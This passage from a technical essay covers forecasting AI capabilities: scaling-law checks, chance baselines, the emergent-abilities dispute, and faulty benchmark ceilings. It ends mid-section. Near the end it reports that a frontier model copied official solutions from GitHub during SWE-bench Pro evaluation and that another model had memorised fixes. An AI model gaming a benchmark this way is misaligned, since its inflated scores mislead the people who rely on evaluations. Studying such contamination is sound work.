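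In experiments with two-layer models, Barkeshli and colleagues found exponents of 0.74 for model size and 0.39 for data when they excluded embedding parameters. When they included these parameters and kept the same learning-rate schedule, the two exponents were nearly equal. The first pair only partly matches the old result, because 0.39 is well above the old data exponent of 0.27 and the two exponents should add up to about 1. Earlier work by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song also traced much of the disagreement to embedding parameters, but found that the schedule and other factors contributed. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that these factors may matter more in deeper models.

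### Which trend was wrong

The check used three trends: how loss falls with compute, how loss falls with data, and how fast data should grow with compute. The third produced the conflict. If we keep the other constants of Kaplan and colleagues and change only the data exponent from 0.27 to 0.50, the loss predicted by the data law falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as under the compute law, and the crossing moves from 10^4 to about 10^39 petaflop-days. With any data exponent above 0.050/0.095 = 0.53, the compute law never passes below the data law. This calculation mixes constants from different experiments, but it shows how strongly the crossing depended on the recommended growth in data.

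The remedy was to train on more data, and the loss did not have to level off at 1.7 nats. The check correctly showed that the three trends could not all continue, but it did not show which one would fail or at what scale. Nor did it show that the division of compute between model size and data was already wrong for much smaller runs, where the predicted losses were compatible. The pure power laws for compute and data cannot hold forever either, but that follows from their lack of a floor rather than from the check.

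This conflict cannot arise with the Chinchilla form. The formula predicts a loss of E + B/D^β for an unlimited model, and the loss for any finite model is higher by A/N^α. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, both parts of the reducible loss fall at the same rate, C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the two lines are parallel. Kaplan and colleagues could detect a conflict because they had fitted one law to the course of training with ample data and the other to runs that reread a fixed set of tokens until the test loss stopped falling.

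The Chinchilla formula can be consistent and still inaccurate. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network, fitted to 240 of the original runs, and cut the squared error on held-out runs by almost half. When they fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size, the exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula assumes the same exponent for every size.

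### Information shared by a picture and its caption

A fitted trend can also conflict with a limit from information theory. Henighan and colleagues defined the infogain of a model trained on captioned pictures as

infogain = I(caption, picture) / L(caption)

Here I is the model's estimate of the information the caption and the picture share, and L is the total loss on the caption. The shared information cannot exceed the caption's entropy, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.

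To measure I for models that generate pictures from text, the researchers compared the loss on each picture with its real caption and with a blank one. A model trained only on captioned pictures handles blank captions badly, which inflates the difference, so they first trained the models for another 10,000 steps on an equal mix of pictures with real and blank captions. Without this extra training, the estimate of I was about twice as large.

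Infogain grew with parameter count N as λ · log(N/N_c), where λ and N_c are fitted constants. This logarithm has no upper limit, but it would pass Infogain's limit of 1 only at around 10^40 parameters. Henighan and colleagues had hoped that this limit might indicate the largest useful model, but they considered it unrealistic to extend the trend that far.

They could not derive the logarithm for pictures, but they did so for a similar case, the information shared by two consecutive passages of T tokens each. At position t in a text, the loss of a language model is roughly

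L(N) + (L_U − L(N)) / t^p

where L_U is the unigram entropy, L(N) is the loss with a very long context, and p is less than 1. The second passage is easier to predict after the first because its tokens come later in the context. Adding up this saving over all T positions gives a shared information proportional to L_U − L(N). The loss L(N) falls as N^(−α), and for small changes N^(−α) ≈ 1 − α · ln N, which produces the logarithm.

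The approximation fails long before the trend reaches 1. With an exponent of 0.07, a model 100 times larger has 72% of the original loss, but the approximation gives 68%. For a model 1.6 million times larger, the approximation gives a loss of zero, and for anything larger, a negative loss. The full expression levels off. If p is 0.5 and the passages are long, the shared information cannot exceed about 59% of the loss on the second passage alone, even if L(N) fell to zero. A forecaster who expected infogain to reach 1 would therefore overestimate how much the models can gain.

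A measured infogain above 1 could come from inconsistencies in the model's probabilities, so it would not necessarily disprove the theory. Henighan and colleagues give the example of an MD5 hash, a string of seemingly random characters computed from another piece of text. A model that cannot do the computation might give a higher probability to a sentence that names the text and states its hash than to the hash alone. These probabilities are inconsistent because the sentence contains the hash, and they would make the estimate of shared information too large.

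### Predicting the data exponent from text

Theory can sometimes supply a slope as well as a limit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent of the data law from two properties of the text:

α_D = γ / (2β)

The first property is the exponent γ in Hilberg's proposal that the entropy H_n of the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches the entropy rate as n^(−γ). The second, β, describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The researchers count how often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart, subtract the frequency expected by chance, and measure the strongest remaining pattern, whose strength falls as n^(−β).

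The formula follows in three steps:

1. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the pair counts has a size of about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a link at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this.
2. The longest usable context is therefore about n* = D^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. If the model learns to use that context well, its excess loss is about (n*)^(−γ), which equals D^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained models from scratch on samples of increasing size and compared the slope of the loss with the formula:

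| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177 to 0.195 (5 smallest samples); 0.149 to 0.175 (12 smallest) |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 smallest samples) |

The agreement is good, although on TinyStories the interval for 12 samples barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length. The prediction for WikiText is also fairly loose. Its central value implies that halving the excess loss would take about 140 times as much data, but the margin of error runs from 65 to 390 times.

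A second test was run separately for each context length. The loss after n tokens of context, multiplied by n^γ, should follow a single curve for all n when plotted against D/n^(2β). The curves largely coincided for both texts. For one model design, LLaMA, the best match on TinyStories came with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With that β, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the overall loss of the LLaMA models still agreed with 0.185.

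The formula has no constants to adjust, but measuring its inputs requires some choices. The researchers could not calculate H_n directly because there are too many possible contexts, so they estimated it from the loss of a model trained on the largest sample. For WikiText, γ comes from only three points on the estimated H_n curve. The link between tokens in WikiText also weakens with distance at two rates. The researchers used the rate for distances up to about 32 tokens because their models' usable context fell in that range.

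Another weakness is that the theory describes the loss above the floor, which is the entropy rate, but the researchers fitted both γ and the learning curves' slope to the total loss. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that leaving out the floor can make an exponent much too small. The prediction and the measurement could therefore agree partly because they share this bias, and the test provides little evidence about where the floor lies.

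The models had fewer than a billion parameters and a usable context of only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the formula holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The formula also requires that a model quickly learn to use its available context. If the model learns this more slowly, the loss falls with a smaller exponent than the formula gives.

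The formula does not cover the random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues. In these sequences, the next position depends only on the current one, and the dependence between distant positions fades exponentially instead of as a power law. The loss of two-layer transformers still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. Counting how often each step occurs would give an exponent of 1. A learning curve can therefore follow a power law without power laws in the data, although power laws in text may still explain the slope for language models.

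## Random guessing and the bottom of the benchmark scale

Most people follow AI progress through test scores instead of loss. The lower limit of a test score is the chance level, which is usually easy to calculate. Scores close to it are a poor basis for forecasting, as Rosenfeld found when his small models performed near chance.

### The normalised score

A normalised score measures how far a model has come from guessing towards the best possible result:

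normalised score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

On a four-option test with a ceiling of 100%, a score of 40% has a normalised value of (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. If faulty questions lower the ceiling, this normalised score rises. On a yes/no test, the same 40% normalises to −0.20, which is worse than guessing.

The conversion also changes the apparent rate of progress. A model that goes from 30% to 35% on a four-option test answers a sixth more questions correctly, but its normalised score doubles, from 0.067 to 0.133. A power law fitted to raw accuracy will therefore have a different exponent from one fitted to the normalised score.

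Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied the formula, with a ceiling of 1, to multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the formula to combine 59 benchmarks into a capabilities index, and lowers the ceiling for benchmarks where it knows the share of faulty questions.

### What counts as guessing

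The chance level is 1/k if every question has k options, and the average of 1/k over the questions if the number of options varies. A test with equal numbers of two-option and five-option questions has a chance level of 35%. The chance level is close to zero for free-response questions. A random guess at a three-digit number, for example, is right once in 900 tries on average.

A uniform guess is a weak baseline if some answers are more common than others. If "no" is correct for 70% of the questions on a yes/no test, a uniform guesser gets 50%, but a model that always answers "no" gets 70% without reading the questions. That model's normalised score is 0.40 if the baseline is 50%, but zero if the baseline is the 70% earned by always giving the most common answer.

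Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance level for each multiple-choice test by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOP. This accounts for biases, such as one toward short answers, that can move a nearly untrained model's score away from 1/k.

Trying several prompts raises the baseline further. Developers often test many wordings or sets of worked examples and report the best score, and the best of several random guessers will usually beat 1/k. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculated the expected best score from its distribution. If F(m) is the probability that one guesser gets at most m of n questions right, the probability that the best of t independent guessers gets at most m right is F(m)^t. For 100 yes/no questions and ten prompts, the expected best score is 57.5% instead of 50%. With 1,000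 questions, it takes more than 10,000 prompts to reach 57.5%. For 100 four-option questions, the expected best score of ten guessers is about 32%.

One study tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 BIG-Bench tasks, with up to 200 questions per task and up to 200 prompts. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. Four tasks accounted for 44 of the 56. Comparing against the best guesser may be somewhat too strict, because it assumes independent guesses, whereas a model's answers to different prompts tend to be similar.

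For its index, Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across test settings, so weak models' scores on small tests may be slightly too high.

### Sampling error near chance

If a model has a true accuracy of p, its measured accuracy on a test with n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that guesses at random on 100 four-option questions, this is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

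The error is slightly larger in the middle of the scale, at 5 points for an accuracy of 50%, but a model there is 25 points above chance, so the error hardly matters. A model with a true accuracy of 26.5% is only 1.5 points above chance, and on about two tests in five it will get 25 questions or fewer right. Its normalised score is then zero or negative and has no logarithm, so a forecaster cannot plot it on log-log axes.

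Measuring a gain of one point over chance with a standard error of half a point takes 7,500 questions. MMLU has 14,042, so a guesser's score has a standard error of 0.4 points, but many BIG-Bench tasks have 100 questions or fewer.

### What a flat start does to a forecast

Suppose that the normalised score s on a four-option test follows an S-shaped curve on which s/(1 − s) triples with every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster tests three models, up to 10^22 FLOP, and draws a straight line through their accuracies:

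| Compute (FLOP) | Normalised score | True accuracy | Line fitted to the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.01 | 25.7% | 25.3% |
| 10^21 | 0.03 | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| 10^22 | 0.08 | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| 10^23 | 0.21 | 40.9% | 33.5% |
| 10^24 | 0.45 | 58.6% | 36.2% |
| 10^25 | 0.71 | 78.1% | 38.9% |

The line is within a point of all three measured models, but at 10^25 FLOP it is 39 points too low.

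This assumes perfect measurements. The slope is only 2.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, and with 100 questions its standard error is 3.2 points. In about one case in five, the fitted line would slope downward and the forecast would be no progress.

Including models near chance flattens the fitted line even after larger models have improved. A line through the first five points predicts 60% at 10^25 FLOP, whereas a line through only the fourth and fifth predicts 76%, close to the true 78%. However, the steeper line exceeds the 100% maximum before 10^27 FLOP.

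### Leaving out, modelling or resampling low scores

The simplest response is to drop tests on which small models are guessing. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tests and kept the 17 on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they predicted the average error on these 17 tests to within 3%. They also predicted the average over all 46 to within 3%, but this is less impressive because a score that stays at chance is easy to predict. Individual tests were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of a description, two of three forecasts were off by about 80%.

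Krajewski and colleagues dropped individual runs instead, and fitted only those at least 5 points above chance. They used the curve

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, normalised for multiple-choice tests, and C is compute. Q goes to 0 when compute is very small and to 1 when it is very large. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much. Over twelve benchmarks the average error was 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law, though each curve did better on six of them.

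Selecting runs by their measured score biases the fit and makes small models look better than they are, because lucky runs stay in and unlucky ones drop out. On 100 four-option questions, a pure guesser has about a 15% chance of scoring at least 5 points above chance. The method also cannot forecast scores on a test where every model is still guessing.

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, keep the low scores but give them little weight. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

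P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the probability of a correct guess. Suppose a model knows the answer to a four-option question with a probability of 1%, and guesses otherwise. The formula implies that its answer provides about 1/500 as much statistical information about its ability as the answer of a model that knows with a probability of 50%. For a free-answer question, where c is zero, the ratio is only about 1/25. Most of the loss of information is due to guessing, not to the low ability itself.

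When answers are free-form, researchers can therefore also measure low success rates by sampling many attempts. A success rate of 0.1% usually produces no successes in 100 attempts, but 100,000 attempts give about 100 successes and a relative error of 10%. OpenAI used low success rates in a forecast for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate on programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute.

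When a model fails every attempt at a task, the result only puts an upper bound on its success rate. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. For small p, this falls below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n, so n failures imply with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this "rule of three" to decide when a model is incapable of a task. After 1,000 failures, "incapable" means a success rate below 0.3%, which a larger model could still raise to a useful level.

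### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities cannot be predicted from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. For GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on MMLU, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

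Chance-level scores in smaller models can wrongly suggest that scaling won't help, as one of their examples shows. Word in Context is a yes/no test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance when given one worked example. OpenAI suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a similar-sized model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design as GPT-3, scored above chance with about eight times as much compute. With several worked examples, GPT-3 had reached about 55% on the development questions, but this gain disappeared on the test set.

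Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps came mainly from the choice of metric and from tests with too few questions. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has five tokens. If the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5:

| Probability per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
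|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A model in the first row would most likely answer none of 100 questions correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. Four GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on long answers jumped at the largest sizes, but counting wrong tokens in the same outputs showed smooth progress. With more test questions, all four models scored above chance even on exact match. Choosing a suitable metric also produced apparent jumps in image networks, which had no history of them.

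In BIG-Bench, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. How much this shows depends on how common the two metrics are. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

The argument is convincing for arithmetic but weaker for multiple choice. Wei and colleagues had already considered the lack of partial credit and called it at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared in classification tasks. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy stayed near random. This shows that models can improve without becoming more accurate, but they could not use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise.

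### The Brier score has a chance level too

For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo switched to the Brier score. It takes the squared difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then adds these up. Lower scores are better. Under this metric, the jumps disappeared for LaMDA, a family of Google models.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues objected that a model's Brier score can fall without the model learning anything about the questions. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only a score below 0.75 is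 progress. Du and colleagues applied this baseline to the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that the published scores were divided by the number of options, and found that only the largest model beat chance.

They also trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam (C-Eval), and mathematics word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. On the two exams, the probability of the correct answer had the same threshold as accuracy.

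The MMLU result has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a shortage of questions cannot explain it. Still, the threshold does not help much with forecasting. A developer can use a scaling law to predict when a model will reach a loss of 2.2, but can identify 2.2 as the threshold only from models that have already passed it. The threshold also depends on the text and the tokenizer, as any loss per token does.

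In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) also found that the Brier score was not enough to make results predictable. They followed individual questions through each step of the scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in a difficult science set, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, this was true of only 40%. The correlations fell further for accuracy.

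Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong ones 3%, 1% and 1%, with the rest going to text outside the four options. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% and the wrong ones 7%, 2% and 2%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but its share among the options has fallen from 29% to 27%, and both models choose the same wrong answer. A forecaster who tracks only the probability of the correct answer gets a smooth curve, but can't forecast accuracy from it alone.

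### Forecasting from models that are still at chance

An average at chance can also hide trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily. At first the two trends offset each other, so the average stayed flat. It rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict the threshold for this sharp rise and the performance beyond it. This is possible only if the groups contain enough questions to show a trend.

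A forecaster who has only one model of each size could also mistake an unlucky training run for a limit of that size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia models of each size that differed in their random starting point. On a simple repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned to give the correct next token, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The models also learned it at different points in training. The share of runs that succeed is a better quantity to extrapolate, but measuring it requires training several models of each size. The study counts a task as solved when the correct token has the highest probability, so the metric may cause part of the sharpness of the shift from failure to success.

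*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looks for a warning sign inside the network instead of in its score. The ability it studies comes from induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. In simple artificial languages, an internal precursor gave no false alarms in ten runs. The researchers then built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself. In ten runs on that language where induction heads could not form, the same precursor gave a false alarm every time. Combining several signs based on the mechanism removed the false alarms and predicted the order in which runs would acquire the ability. These methods forecast when an ability will appear during one training run, not how large a model must be to have it. They also require knowing the mechanism in advance, and nobody has a comparable account of how models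 learn to answer MMLU questions.

Results on ordinary benchmarks are still mixed. Lourie and colleagues cite an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and conclude that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

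## Faulty questions and the top of the benchmark scale

The highest possible score on a benchmark is harder to find than the chance level because it depends on mistakes the test's writers missed. A model that answers every question correctly still loses points if the official answer is wrong, if the key lists only one of several good answers, or if the grading software rejects correct work.

### How test errors lower the ceiling

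The score ceiling is the probability that a correct answer gets credit, averaged over all questions. Suppose a 100-question exam has 4 questions with a wrong key and 4 with two equally good answers, only one of which is in the key. A perfect system gets no points for the first 4, about 2 points for the ambiguous ones, and all 92 points for the rest, so the ceiling is 94%.

Programming benchmarks have similar faults. SWE-bench gives a model a code repository and a description of a problem, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. The tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description doesn't mention this name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the description covers one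 bug but the tests check the fixes for three.

Overly weak tests let incomplete fixes pass, but they do not lower the ceiling, because a perfect fix also passes. To find the ceiling, a forecaster therefore needs to count only the faulty questions that reject correct answers.

### The effect on a forecast

A score of 90% on a four-option exam, where chance is 25%, gives a normalised score of 0.65/0.75 = 0.87 if the ceiling is 100%, and 0.65/0.69 = 0.94 if it is 94%. Forecasters who fit a sigmoid usually work with the log-odds of the normalised score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), because a simple sigmoid becomes a straight line on that scale. The log-odds are 1.87 with the 100% ceiling and 2.79 with the 94% ceiling.

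Suppose that an earlier model with a hundredth of the compute scored 60%. A straight line through the two models gives these forecasts:

| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds at 60% | Log-odds at 90% | Gain per tenfold compute | Forecast for another hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.13 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 98.5% |
| 94% | 0.03 | 2.79 | 1.38 | 93.7% |

A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% when the true ceiling is 94% predicts a score that no model can reach and underestimates how steeply the sigmoid rises. The opposite mistake makes the forecast almost 5 points too low.

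Sampling error also matters more near the ceiling. On 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about one point. A one-point change moves the log-odds by about 0.12 if the ceiling is 100%, but by about 0.27 if it is 94%. The log-odds are undefined for a score above the assumed ceiling.

### Reviewing the questions

The most thorough way to estimate a ceiling is to have experts check every question. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but many faults remained.

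Faulty questions tend to be among those that good models get wrong, so checking only those questions saves work. OpenAI later audited the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Of all the audited tasks, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

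That is 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model can pass them and all the others are sound, the ceiling is 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. Most of the gap between that score and 100% could therefore be due to the tests. The audited tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% should not be applied to the whole benchmark. Doing so would give a ceiling of about 41%, roughly half of what models had already scored.

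Language models can now do part of this work. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two models whether each task's tests would reject a reasonable correct fix, and flagged the task only if both answered yes. On a held-out set of labelled tasks, this method caught 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark.

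To test the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict requirements, then reran 2,186 failed fixes from the 30 best entries on the Verified leaderboard, and 61% passed. Some of the passing fixes may still be wrong, since loosening any test lets more fixes pass. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed fixes passed. Counting every new pass as correct would raise each entry's score by 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, which they treat as an upper bound.

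### Estimating the lowest possible error from disagreement

Some questions have no certain answer. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show a cat and 30% show a dog, the best guess is always "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. For a task with two classes, the lowest possible error rate, known as the Bayes error, is the average of this unavoidable part over all cases:

β = average of min(p, 1 − p)

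where p is the probability of the first class for a given case. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it by averaging exactly this quantity over a sample. They need no classifier and do not even need the pictures, only the probabilities. With exact probabilities for 10,000 pictures, their bound puts the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

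In practice, the probabilities come from the share of people who choose each label, and too few labellers make the error estimate too low. With one labeller there is no disagreement, so the estimated error is zero. With two labellers and a true p of 0.6, the expected estimate is 0.24 instead of 0.40. The bias shrinks as more people label each picture. Ishida and colleagues can also remove it if they know which class is more likely for each picture.

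They tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which they merged into two classes in four ways. About 50 people had labelled each test picture. In all four versions, a vision transformer's error was below the supposed minimum. The researchers suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, but its error was still below the supposed minimum on a fresh set of pictures.

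The limit was probably estimated for a different task from the one the network was scored on. The creators of CIFAR-10 found the pictures by searching for category names, then shrank them to 32×32 pixels. The 50 labellers had to choose a category for each picture from the shrunken version alone, so they were less certain than the original labels warranted, which raised the estimated minimum. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn at random from the 50 people's answers, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

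The method can also estimate limits for decisions without an objectively right answer. The researchers used reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to estimate the lowest possible error in predicting acceptance, which was 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year. This assumes that the final decision is a random draw with a probability set by the scores. A predictor that also used the papers themselves might do better.

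### Why human performance is not a ceiling

Hestness and colleagues argue that any error people avoid cannot be irreducible, so the ceiling must be at least as high as the best human score. It can be much higher, because a model need not share the fatigue, haste or lack of knowledge that lead people to make mistakes.

Suppose three experts each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. At least two of them are right on 89.6% of the questions, so a majority vote scores higher than any one expert. The questions and the answer key are the same, so 80% cannot be the ceiling. A forecaster who levels off a curve at the average expert's score will be too pessimistic.

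### The FrontierMath corrections

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. The benchmark's errors came under scrutiny partly because models were making progress on it.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The final count was higher, with *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listing 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, or 42% of the original 350.

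Epoch AI uses error rates of 43% for the original Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for the original Tier 4 in its capabilities index, so the ceilings are 57% and 60%. A score of 48% on the old Tier 4 is therefore 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 of the attainable score. The log-odds of that fraction are 1.39, compared with −0.08 if the ceiling were 100%. A forecaster who ignored the errors would have placed a model with this score just below the middle of the sigmoid and expected up to 52 more points on the old test, when only 12 were available.

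The correction is approximate, because a model can still match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the question's writer, or guess what a garbled question meant. But the old ceiling came from faults in the test rather than a mathematical limit. To raise it, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

### SWE-bench Pro and scores above a supposed ceiling

SWE-bench Pro is a good test of the method because models scored higher than an audit seemed to allow. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

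A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task must have passed many of the broken ones to get there:

| Source of the count | Broken tasks | Ceiling if none are passable | Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated pipeline | 200 (27.4%) | 72.6% | 56 |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | about 219 (30%) | 70% | 75 |
| Engineers' review | 249 (34.1%) | 65.9% | 105 |

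Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tests that are too weak. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without them, the ceilings rise to about 77% and 75%, still below 80.3%.

Tasks with over-strict tests are often passable too. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, against 88% of the others. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied a stricter standard to SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and counted a test as over-strict only if it rejected a concrete fix found valid in the audit. It found such a fix for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks. A model can still pass these tasks if it happens to write a fix closer to the original fix.

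A model that solved every sound task in SWE-bench Pro would need to pass 34% of the broken ones to score 80.3%, which is close to the 31% on Verified. If it solved only 88% of the sound tasks, it would need to pass 62% of the broken ones, so lucky matches probably do not explain all the passes on broken tasks.

Copied solutions could account for much of the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied official solutions from GitHub, a website that hosts code, on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of the 351 still counted as solved. That drop of 114 tasks is larger than the 75 that need explaining. The paper also cites a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular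 AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

Memorisation during training has the same effect but is harder to block. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later release of the software. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and no model it tested could reproduce a complete official fix. For Pro, the evidence for copying at test time is therefore stronger than the evidence for memorisation.

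The weakest of the explanations is that the audit counted too many tasks as broken. Dan and colleagues ran separate automated audits, which also happened to flag 200 tasks, and engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. If OpenAI's estimate were too high by the same proportion, the ceiling would be about 77%, which is still too low. Of the 45 rejected flags, 26 concerned leaked solutions, which do not lower the ceiling.

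The score of 80.3% therefore rules out a hard ceiling of 70%, but the audit could still be right about the tasks. Faulty tasks that can still be passed, together with copying, could explain the score above 70%. How much each contributes is unknown because the figures come from different models and runs.

A third audit leads to a similar conflict. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had a language model judge solutions to 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat reported that the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. If the 24% rate held for the whole benchmark, a perfect model would score about 76%, but 30 tasks are a small sample.

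### What happened after the repairs

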